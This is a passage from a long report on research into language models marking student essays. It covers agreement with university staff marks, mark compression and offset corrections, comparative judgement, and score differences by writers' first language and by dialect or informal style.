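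It isn't clear why. The essay questions, the students' writing and the marking customs all differed between the universities. Each assignment also had only one final staff mark, so it's possible that the Manchester Met marks were themselves less consistent. A lecturer at a fourth university can't tell which of these differences would matter there.

The best instruction also differed between universities. Gemini made its smallest errors overall with no rubric, but at Cambridge that instruction ranked 18th of the 27 instructions, and the best one included the full rubric. The rankings at different universities were often unrelated or reversed. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the Cambridge trial used only 27 essays, but a department that tests instructions on a few dozen essays will have the same problem.

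Earlier research is just as uneven. Among the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, most of those that reported QWK had values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70. Within a single 2024 study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instruction and the set of essays. Agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. Some of those collections have been online for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Only seven of the 65 studies used essays that test knowledge of a subject, as most university assignments do. Reported results also vary because computer scientists more often publish their best result, while education researchers more often publish a fuller range. Li and colleagues decided not to calculate an average, which seems right, because the tasks differ so much that an average would be of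 little use to a lecturer interested in any one of them.

Models can agree closely with human markers in the right setting. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models scored Estonia's national school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. But a national exam board can check a system thoroughly on one exam and then use it across the country. The 761 psychology assignments came from 50 modules and answered 87 different briefs, and each brief could need its own check.

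### What people and models reward

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 properties of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and number of spelling errors. Staff marks correlated reliably with five of these properties, and the combined machine mark correlated reliably with 20. Both staff and models gave higher marks to longer, more informative work with a richer vocabulary. The models also gave higher marks for complex sentences, which had no detectable effect on staff marks.

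These properties of the text and the student's university together accounted for 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in staff marks. Part of this gap must come from chance in the staff marks, which no property of the text can predict. But even if half the variation in staff marks were chance, the same factors would account for only about 22% of the other half. The models therefore seem to depend more on the surface of the writing than staff do, although the pattern was much weaker at Nottingham than at the other two universities.

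Studies of school and language-learner essays give mixed evidence on whether models favour length more than people do. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that human raters often gave longer essays higher scores, whereas ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's open model, took more account of spelling and grammar. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested newer open models on three public collections of essays. On American school essays, length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the best model tested. On essays by English learners, the correlation was 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for the model's.

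Models more often give a lot of weight to the language itself. On the English learners' essays, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale, but was close to them on cohesion. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with 37 German teachers on ten criteria, and Corsi and colleagues cite it as evidence that models give more weight to language than to content. Good prose deserves some credit, since all three English universities list style among their criteria. But the assignments are mainly meant to test knowledge of psychology, and a model that rewards elaborate sentences may undermark a student who knows the subject well but writes plainly, perhaps in a second language.

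### Repeated runs, new instructions and new versions

Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, using the developers' interface with the randomness setting at its minimum. Claude and Gemini were almost perfectly consistent, giving a different degree class on at least one run for about 2% and 1% of the assignments respectively, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website, as a student or lecturer would, and had it mark 15 essays five times on seven criteria. Depending on the criterion, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.7–4.8 marks for GPT-4o and 1.9–5.9 for GPT-5.1 Instant. An overall mark that averages the seven criteria should vary less, but Claude and Gemini may still be less consistent in a chat window than they were in Corsi and colleagues' tests.

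The effect of the instruction depends on the model. Across the 27 instructions, Gemini's root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks. Claude's ranged from 10.5 to 11.7, and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. Telling the models the usual share of each class reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. The warning about overusing the middle of the scale helped none of the models and made Claude slightly worse. The full rubric also helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

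It's strange that the full rubric didn't help, since a prompted model is supposed to apply it. Li and colleagues saw a tendency towards better agreement with detailed rubrics and marked examples, though they couldn't test it. Kucia and colleagues found that the rubric's effect depended on the task. The full rubric raised the QWK of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave a single overall score, but a bare list of criteria usually worked better when it had to score several traits. The English universities also wanted a single mark, but the full rubric didn't help there. In Lundgren's study, four different instructions made little difference to GPT-4. These findings don't establish a rule for writing instructions. The results are averages over many essays, so two instructions with the same average error can still give one student quite different marks.

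There is much less evidence about what happens when the model version changes. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did, but a newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. Kay and colleagues measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when differences between runs are small compared with differences between essays. It was 0.84–0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.50–0.91 for the newer GPT-5.1 Instant. Their fifteen essays are too few to say much about either model, but the result is a reason to repeat the checks after an upgrade. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pack, Barrett and Escalante in which models gave different scores to identical essays by English learners. They add that a company can change a model without telling its users, so a department may not know that it needs a new check.

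### Severity offsets and a worked correction

The two models in Kay and colleagues' study tended to give the 50 essays higher marks than humans did, which *Times Higher Education* reported under the headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). At the three English universities, however, every model marked lower than the staff on average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks. Most of the open models' scores in Kucia and colleagues' study were also too low.

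Compression alone can produce a severity offset in either direction. If a model pulls all marks towards the low 60s, a weak set of essays will get marks that are too high on average, and a strong set will get marks that are too low. The offset therefore depends on the essays as well as the model. A model can also compress marks severely and still have a small offset. At Cambridge, Gemini's average was 1.1 marks below the staff's, an SMD of about −0.12, which is within the customary limit of 0.15. But its marks there had less than half the spread of the staff's, the worst compression of any model at any university.

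The usual correction is to have staff mark a sample, calculate the average difference between their marks and the machine's, and add that difference to every later machine mark. Corsi and colleagues did this with the assignments they had set aside, and Claude's correction came to 3.9 marks. On the 608 test assignments, it reduced Claude's average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46.

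The effect varies with the quality of the work. The second column of this table estimates Claude's marks for work at four levels, based on its average mark and on its marks rising by three for every ten-mark rise in the staff's. The third column adds 3.9 to each estimate. The last column also doubles each mark's distance from the average, to restore some of the lost spread.

| Staff mark | Claude's typical mark | After adding 3.9 | After also stretching |
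|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 54 | 58 | 52 |
| 55 | 57 | 61 | 58 |
| 65 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 75 | 63 | 67 | 70 |

Adding 3.9 to Claude's marks nearly corrects the mark for the assignment at 65 and improves the one for the assignment at 75, but it makes the marks for the two weaker assignments less accurate. An essay that staff marked as a Third now gets a high 2:2. Stretching appears to correct the typical marks in the table, but it can also widen the gaps between Claude's marks for essays that staff marked the same. Suppose staff gave two essays 65 and Claude gave them 56 and 64. After stretching, Claude's marks are 16 apart instead of eight. When Corsi and colleagues stretched Claude's marks to match the spread of the staff's, QWK rose further, to 0.49, but the average error rose to 7.6 marks, higher than with no correction.

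Neither step changes the order of the assignments, so if Claude has ranked a fluent but shallow essay above a plain but better one, that error remains. A single correction also assumes that the offset is the same for all kinds of work. At Manchester Met, the combined mark was 6.0 marks too low for research reports and 1.4 too low for coursework essays, so one correction for both would leave the reports too low and the essays too high.

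Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets before anything else, though they didn't test a correction. They asked how many human-scored essays are needed to show that an offset exists. Five were enough for most traits of the English learners' essays, because the models were so harsh, but up to 1,460 were needed where the offset was tiny. Measuring an offset is harder than showing that it exists. Claude's errors on the university assignments had a standard deviation of about nine marks, so a sample of 20 would give the offset to within about four marks either way, a margin as large as the correction itself. With the 153 assignments in the researchers' sample, the margin is about one and a half marks.

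### Human markers also disagree

Staff marks are an imperfect standard, since human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units, and was lower on some optional ones. In a 1990 study of university exam answers, the correlation was 0.47–0.72 when neither marker saw the other's mark. The rank correlation between the staff's marks and those of the best model at each university was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Met. The Cambridge figure is within the human range, and the other two are at or below the bottom of it.

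Inconsistency among human markers also makes the models look less accurate than they are. Suppose that the correlation between two staff markers is 0.6. Even a marker who always gave the true mark would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with either of them. Chance in the staff's marks could also account for some of the apparent compression. If one marker gives an essay 75 in a set that averages 63.5, a second marker would on average give it about 70, because some of the 75s were too high by chance. Claude's typical mark for such work was 63, or 67 after the correction. On these assumptions, chance would explain more than half of the eight-mark shortfall that remains after the correction. The real share is probably smaller, because the universities had moderated the marks, which should make them more consistent than one person's first judgement.

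A second human marker reduces inconsistency because the two markers' mistakes partly cancel out. This works much less well with models. All three models marked higher than the staff, or all three marked lower, on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Errors in the staff marks may again explain part of this overlap, since three accurate models would all appear to err in the same direction if the staff mark was wrong. But the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed with the staff least. A department that checks one model's marks against another's will therefore see a lot of agreement whether or not the marks are right.

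### Picking the better of two pieces

Comparative judgement, the method behind No More Marking's rankings, avoids marks altogether. A statistical model turns the judges' many choices between two pieces into a scale. In the standard version, each piece has a quality value, and the chance that piece A beats piece B depends on the difference between their values, *a* and *b*:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

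If two pieces have equal values, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A piece whose value is one unit higher than the other's should win 73% of the time, and one whose value is two units higher should win 88% of the time. The software estimates the values that best fit all the choices. Because the judge never gives a number, it can't mark too generously or bunch its marks in the middle.

No More Marking, which sells assessments based on comparing pairs of pieces, first asked language models to mark each piece directly. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, a 2025 post that doesn't name the model, the company describes "baffling errors" and frequent disagreement with people. Results were much better when the model chose the better of two pieces. In an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14, teachers made 133,983 such choices, and the AI agreed with 83% of them.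 In half of the disagreements, the two pieces were no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and in only 324 were they more than 80 points apart.

These are good results on a very large sample, but the agreement figure is hard to compare with those from the universities. Choosing at random from each pair would match the teachers half the time, and the percentage also depends on how many pairs were easy. No More Marking says that all the very large disagreements so far have been human errors, such as a teacher's failure to read difficult handwriting. The company itself decided who was wrong, and this claim would be more convincing if independent readers had judged the disagreements without knowing which choice was the machine's.

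The method also loses one of its strengths when a machine does most of the judging. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from one of England's exam boards, identifies the number of different examiners who judge each piece as the method's biggest advantage, because no single rogue judgement decides the result. If one model makes 90% of the choices and tends to favour elaborate sentences, it will do so in pair after pair, and essays with those sentences will rank higher as a result. A ranking also doesn't show where a First begins, so university staff would still have to set the boundaries, and many modules have too few essays on the same question to make a ranking worthwhile.

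### What students would get from machine marks

The machine marks didn't count towards anyone's degree, so the study can't show how such marks would have affected students. *AI与人* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that in other work from the same project, many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. The researchers also shortened AI-written comments, which were three to eight times as long as the staff's, to match the staff's in length. Staff and students then couldn't tell which were which, but they thought less of the AI's comments once they knew AI had written them, so their objection can't have been only to the quality of the comments.

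According to Zhang, the project's report recommends that people always decide the final mark and that AI serve at most as a "second pair of eyes", for instance by flagging assignments where the two marks are far apart. Compression limits the usefulness of such flags. The combined mark was off by an average of almost 12 marks at both ends of the scale, so a flag for gaps of ten or more would pick out a large share of the Firsts and the failing work, even when staff had marked them correctly. A department could reduce the problem by comparing each gap with the usual gap for work at that level. Corsi and colleagues suggest using a model that always gives the same work the same mark to check whether human standards drift from year to year. That would work only while the model stayed the same.

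Many students already ask chatbots what mark their drafts would get. Kay and colleagues concluded that these estimates weren't reliable enough to help students judge their own work before it was marked. The estimates tended to be too high for weak essays, so the students who most need a warning are the least likely to get one.

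## TOEFL essays: scores by the writer's first language

Language models often give more weight to grammar and sentence style than human markers do, which could lower the scores of people who write in a second language. Researchers can check this directly with essays from the TOEFL, the English test that ETS runs mainly for university applicants, because ETS has published thousands of them with each writer's first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) tested a fine-tuned scorer on these essays. The scorer gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages whose essays ETS had placed in the same band. It is less clear how much of that gap is an error.

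### A scorer trained on 480 essays

The scorer is a version of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download and run. Gayed had already trained it on 480 TOEFL essays on two questions, using a method that keeps the original model's weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones. Each training example contained the official rubric, the question, the essay and the human score, with no explanation of the score. The model learned to output only a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

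Gayed then ran the same scorer on TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. None of the 480 training essays answered any of the collection's eight questions. At least two trained raters had scored each TOEFL11 essay from 1 to 5, but ETS released only three bands: low for final scores of 1.0–2.0, medium for 2.5–3.5 and high for 4.0–5.0. Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

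The model and ETS chose the same band for 77.79% of the essays, and QWK was 0.702, just above the customary minimum. They were within one band of each other on 99.98%, but that is a weak test when there are only three bands. Rating every essay medium would have matched ETS's band on 54.3%. The model handled unfamiliar questions well, with a QWK between 0.677 and 0.730 on each of the eight. Gayed cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3, given only an instruction, reached a QWK of 0.388 on the same collection.

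Like the models that marked the English university assignments, this one overused the middle of the scale. It rated 42.3% of ETS's low essays as medium and rated 27.0% of the high ones lower. The model and ETS's raters differed by two bands on only two essays. The published text of both breaks off mid-sentence, so the raters may have read a different text from the one the model scored.

### Why comparisons must stay within a band

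ETS's raters put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. In the low band, the shares were 1.4% and 21.2%. A model that makes more mistakes in one band will look less accurate for the group with more essays in that band, even if it treats all languages alike.

Similar overall agreement rates can also hide unequal treatment. The model agreed with ETS on 76.5% of the German speakers' essays and 79.1% of the Japanese speakers', but it tended to score the German speakers' essays higher and the Japanese speakers' lower. The difference shows up within score bands. In the medium band, the model agreed with ETS on 63.6% of the German speakers' essays and 91.9% of the Japanese speakers'. In the high band, the figures were 85.6% and 51.6%. Scoring the German speakers higher increased agreement in the high band and reduced it in the medium band, while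 scoring the Japanese speakers lower had the opposite effect.

QWK was lowest for German speakers, at 0.531, and highest for Turkish speakers, at 0.706, but most of this difference comes from how each group's essays were spread across the score bands. QWK compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Chance disagreement is small when nearly all of a group's essays fall in two bands, so the same errors lower QWK more. If the German speakers' essays had been as spread out as the Turkish speakers', the same number of errors would have given a QWK of about 0.66.

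### The size of the offset

Gayed's main comparison uses the model's original half-point scores within each ETS band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band.

A difference of a third of a point matters most for essays near the boundary between two score bands. Of the essays that ETS rated high, the model moved down to medium 44% of those by speakers of the three East Asian languages and 21% of those by speakers of the four European languages. Of the essays that ETS rated low, it moved up 34% of those in the East Asian group and 52% of those in the European group. If a university used the model's scores and admitted only people in the high band, it would turn away about twice as large a share of qualified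 applicants from the East Asian group as from the European group.

The last column of this table gives each language's offset in standard deviations of the model's scores within a band. Zero is the average for all 11 languages, so a negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model scored that language's essays lower than ETS's raters did.

| First language | Share of essays ETS rated high | Model agrees on medium essays | Model agrees on high essays | Offset within band |
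|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
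| Japanese | 17.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

The order of the languages was nearly the same in all three bands, so the offset is a steady tendency rather than noise. Gayed reports a similar earlier result from Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers from the same collection. That model was more lenient than ETS's raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers (SMD 0.29).

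### What three bands can hide

Essays in the same band can differ in quality. For example, essays with final scores of 2.5 and 3.5 are both medium. If German speakers' medium essays were mostly near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' mostly near the bottom, even a perfectly accurate scorer would give the German speakers higher scores on average. Gayed accepts that this could explain some or all of the offset, and that the published bands are too broad to determine whether it does.

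The offsets in the table rank the language groups in almost the same order as the share of their essays that ETS rated high, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers did nearly as well on the test as German speakers, and their offset is close to that of French speakers. Arabic speakers did about as badly as Japanese speakers, and their offset is close to that of Chinese speakers. Italian speakers are in the middle on both measures. The data therefore fit a division between stronger and weaker groups better than one between Europe and East Asia, as expected if the stronger groups' essays are also better within each band.

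Chance in the human ratings would add to the effect, because a larger share of a strong group's medium essays would be high ones that the raters happened to underrate. A rough calculation assumes that human scores in the European and East Asian groups each follow a bell curve that fits the group's shares of low, medium and high essays. The groups' average human scores within the medium band would then differ by about 0.1 points. If chance also accounts for 30% of the variation in human scores, the average true quality of the two groups' medium essays would differ by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.33 in the model's scores. Real differences in quality could then explain more than half of the gap, but not all of it. If chance accounted for half of the variation, they would explain nearly the whole gap, but that would be a lot of chance for scores based on at least two trained raters.

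All of this takes the human ratings as the standard. *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*, a study of a different English test, offers some reassurance about such ratings. It divided test takers into 21 language groups and found that individual raters showed minimal bias for or against any group. But the method detects raters who depart from the usual pattern, so it would probably miss a bias that all the raters shared.

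### Does the model react to who the writer seems to be?

A scorer could also infer a writer's background from the text and treat the writer differently because of it. Researchers have long studied how to identify a person's first language from their English writing, usually testing on the TOEFL11 collection. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023) tested general models on this task without training them for it.

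In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues at Monash University looked for a link between such guesses and unfair scores. They gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6–12, about 10% of whom were non-native speakers of English. In one session the model guessed whether the writer was a native speaker. In a separate session it scored the essay from 1 to 6, using a rubric and three marked examples.

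GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for almost every essay, and its guesses were correct 82% of the time on average across the six essay questions. Calling every student a native speaker would have been correct 92% of the time. On one question, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native speakers, and the reported accuracy implies that at least four in five of the students the model labelled non-native were native speakers. If a scorer acted on guesses like these, many of the students it treated unfairly would be native speakers.

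When the model guessed correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. In a regression that adjusted for the small number of non-native writers, the same pattern held overall but was reversed for one of the six questions. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the less accurate scores were too high or too low, so their result isn't evidence that GPT-4o marked non-native writers down.

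It also doesn't show that recognizing a writer caused the errors. The model guessed and scored in separate sessions, so its stated guess couldn't have influenced the score. It may have made a similar inference while scoring, but a simpler explanation is that an essay with many signs of a second language is easier to recognize as non-native and may also be harder to score. A test that changed only what the model is told about the writer's first language could help separate these explanations.

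### English learners in American schools

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) compared four automated scorers on 541 essays that third- and fourth-graders wrote in 2018. About 40% of the students were English learners, the classification American schools use for students who still need support with English. One scorer was the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), the program that Page began in the 1960s, which now combines more than 800 features of the text with deep learning. The other three were language models, all since superseded, prompted with a detailed rubric and five marked essays. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, which owns PEG.

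This table shows each scorer's QWK with human scores.

| Scorer | All essays | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

PEG had the largest gap between the two groups. On a scale from 6 to 30, its scores were off by about 0.7 points more for English learners than for other students, while the prompted models showed no significant difference. But even on English learners' essays, PEG's scores agreed with human scores slightly better than any prompted model's did. If a school replaced PEG with GPT-4o, the gap would narrow mainly because scores for other students would become less accurate.

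Comparing students with the same human score changes the result. English-learner status then explained a further 0.9–1.6% of the variation in the prompted models' errors, which was statistically significant, and 0.6% of the variation in PEG's, which wasn't. These effects are all small, and the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is too slight to show that PEG is fair and the models are not.

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict after GPT-4o scored about 5,200 essays by American middle- and high-school students. The average scores of English learners and other students differed by 0.34 standard deviations, which the researchers considered too small to matter in practice. The human scores led to the same conclusion. However, the researchers didn't compare essays of equal quality. GPT-4o also gave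 mostly 3s and 4s and never a 6, and a scorer that bunches its scores will produce similar averages for almost any two groups.

Bunching can still be unfair to the best writers in a group. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, found that two fine-tuned scorers penalized highly proficient second-language writers in particular. The paper is small and comes from a high school in Georgia, but Gemma's scores for high-band TOEFL essays show the same pattern.

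### How many training answers are enough?

A fine-tuned scorer might do badly on English learners' work because its training included too little of it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this on 21 items from California's eighth-grade science test, where each short written answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. Around 15% of the students were English learners. For each item, they trained four versions of BERT, an early language model: one on English learners' answers, one on other students' answers, one on the natural mixture and one on equal numbers from each group. All four versions were trained on the same number of answers.

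Six of the items had about 30,000 answers from English learners, and another five had about 1,000. On these 11 items, the choice of training answers made no significant difference. The gap between English learners' and other students' average scores also stayed close to the gap in the human scores.

Problems appeared only on the ten items with about 200 answers from English learners. The version trained on those answers alone had a median accuracy of 54%, compared with 74–76% for the other three. The typical gap between the groups was 0.49 points when humans scored the answers and 0.47 when the version trained on the natural mixture did. The gap fell to 0.37 for the version trained on equal numbers of answers from each group, and to 0.14 for the one trained only on English learners' answers.

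These distortions made the gap smaller, so they aren't evidence of harsher scores for English learners. The scorer may have scored them too high, scored everyone else too low, or been poor at telling good answers from bad. The accuracy figures don't show which, because they combine both groups. Since Guo and colleagues limited every training set to the number of answers available from English learners, all four versions had very little training data on the smallest items. The experiment is better evidence against small training sets than against leaving English learners out of large ones.

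Two other findings fit this reading. Scores from Texas's engine, which is trained on thousands of answers to each question, match human scores about as closely on English learners' essays as on others. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025), in *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation*, found that fine-tuned GPT models became less accurate when some score levels were rare in the training data, or when the new essays differed from the training essays. A model trained on few strong essays by second-language writers could have both problems, even if its training set looks large enough overall.

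### Which causes the evidence supports

A shortage of training essays doesn't explain the offsets on the TOEFL. Chinese speakers wrote 83 of the 480 training essays, more than any other group, yet their offset was negative. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which wasn't statistically significant and is in the wrong direction for this explanation. But Gayed could count only the essays used for fine-tuning. The offsets may also come from the general text Gemma was trained on before that, or from the habits of the raters who scored the 480 essays.

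The evidence that models react to a writer's inferred identity is even weaker, because it is a correlation that features of the essays alone could produce.

Features of the writing are the best-supported explanation for score differences by first language, because researchers have changed those features directly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) gave essays non-native phrasing, and one model lowered its scores by an average of 1.35 points and another by 0.90. Some of that penalty may be legitimate on an English test, where the score should partly reflect how idiomatic the phrasing is, but it would be much harder to defend on a history essay.

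With older scoring engines too, which groups gain or lose depends on the features the scorer uses. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) compared ETS's e-rater with human readers on about 1,100 essays that answered two questions. On a six-point scale, e-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 and 0.38 points below the human average on the two questions, and Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 points above it. Gemma's offsets for the two languages are the other way round. The 1999 comparison used full human scores rather than broad bands, so banding can't explain e-rater's differences.

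The relevant difference may not be first language. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did, but not essays from Taiwan, although the two places share a language. What students learn in school or from test coaches could produce this pattern. One possibility is "shell text", ready-made passages that fit almost any essay question, which Ramineni and Williamson (2018) discuss in a later ETS report, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. An engine that counts the features of fluent prose might give a high score to a memorized passage that a human reader would recognize and discount.

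ETS is best placed to find out how much of Gemma's offset is bias, because it could use the original scores behind the three bands to check whether human raters also ranked the European group's essays higher within each band. The same check would be useful for the TOEFL itself. No one's result depended on Gemma, but since 21 January 2026 ETS has used its own AI engine to score the test's writing tasks, which now include an email and a post in an academic discussion. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), the engine learns from human ratings and people oversee its accuracy. According to a notice from Sabancı University in Istanbul, both human raters and the engine do the scoring. If people still rate a share of the essays, ETS can compare their scores with the engine's for each first language on the full scale.

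## African American English and informal style in students' answers

Marking students down for phrasing may be fair on an English test but is hard to defend in mathematics, since "you is adding 200" and "you are adding 200" describe the same step. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (2025), Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, scored math answers differently when they were written in African American English, a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans.

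### One dialect feature at a time

The answers came from ASSISTments, an American online platform for school mathematics, and from schools with many Black students. After a hand check, the researchers had 394 answers, each containing at least one of four features:

- **negative concord**, which marks a negation more than once, as in "He didn't do no homework" (97 answers);
- **levelled subject–verb agreement**, as in "They is not the same" (106);
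- **preterit *done***, where standard English has *did*, as in "I done it this way" (139);
- **habitual *be***, for something that happens regularly, as in "They be on the TV all night" (52).

One researcher copied each answer and replaced only the feature under study with its standard form. The researcher left in spelling mistakes and any other dialect features, so most of the "standard" versions were still partly nonstandard. At least one edit also reversed an answer's meaning. A student had written that "no one can't pay no more than" 12 dollars, and in the edited version anyone could pay more.

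GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The table gives its average scores under two instructions.

| Instruction | Original answer | One feature standardized |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Told to ignore dialect | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Neither difference between the two versions was statistically significant. Under the first instruction, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 points lower for the original answers to 0.09 points higher, so a large average penalty for a single feature is unlikely. The interval is about as wide as one would expect if the analysis had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, and a paired comparison should be able to detect a smaller penalty. The average scores are also low, so the result provides little evidence about strong answers, which could lose more marks.

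### What the new instruction changed

In their second instruction, Siedahmed and colleagues named the four features and told GPT-4o not to mark students down for them. Scores rose by 0.34 points on the original answers and 0.26 on the edited ones. The larger rise is 8.5% of the scale, enough to take a student from 65% to about 73%. They see this as a reason to keep testing such instructions as a way to reduce dialect bias.

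However, the new instruction also changed the rubric. The first version reserved a 4 for correct work "with complete explanation or justification", and the second dropped those words. A more generous rubric could raise both sets of scores even if the model treated dialect the same way. The researchers suggest that some of the rise on the edited answers came from dialect features they had left in, which is possible. Adding the sentences about dialect to the original rubric would have separated the two explanations. Changing the instruction affected scores much more than standardizing a feature did.

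### Informal style in three subjects

The March 2026 experiment by Jadhav and two co-authors, which found that non-native phrasing lowered essay scores, also tested informal language and grammar errors. The researchers wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer in each of the three styles. Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the results from 1 to 10. The researchers told both models to ignore grammar, writing style and nonstandard English.

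This table shows the average number of points lost for each change. The last row gives the average size of the score change across all three styles in the other two subjects, calculated from the published averages.

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays: non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays: grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
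| Mathematics and programming | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Outside essays, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A mathematics answer could end with "boom x = 4" and lose little or nothing. In essays, casual wording lowered scores more than grammar errors did, so the penalties didn't depend only on the number of mistakes.

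The essay penalties may be partly legitimate. It is easy to check that two mathematics answers contain the same steps, but an informal essay may put its argument less precisely than a formal one, and no independent reader checked that the rewritten essays were equally good. The instruction to ignore style did not remove the penalty, but it may have reduced it. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because every answer was scored with that instruction.

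None of the three styles was African American English. Siedahmed and colleagues summarize earlier experiments by Ocumpaugh and others on essays in that dialect. Human readers had marked down its grammatical features more than bad writing. GPT-4 was slightly less biased, but its feedback misidentified parts of speech. Its bias shrank but did not disappear when it was given a description of the dialect and told to treat the essays as if students had been asked to write in their own voice.

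### Why essays are more exposed

A scorer can check a mathematics answer against the correct result, whatever dialect the student writes in. An essay has no answer key, so the scorer must judge it by the language itself, and anything a model associates with good or bad writing can affect the mark. Jadhav and co-authors suggest that models learn these associations from their training text, where formal prose often appears in books and papers and casual prose in forum posts. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

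Models also seem to treat standard English as the default. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested tended to prefer a standard English continuation even when the preceding text was in African American English. Grammatical features of the dialect triggered this preference more strongly than other features.

The school subject probably matters less than what the scorer measures. Kim et al. (2025) studied science essays by 307 eighth-graders and found that PyrEval, a tool that scores content, didn't penalize nonstandard writing. But a mathematics explanation could lose marks if the model misinterpreted it. In African American English, "She busy" means she is busy now, while "She be busy" means she is busy all the time. A scorer that treats *be* as a mistake for *is* misses that difference.

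### Hidden associations in older models

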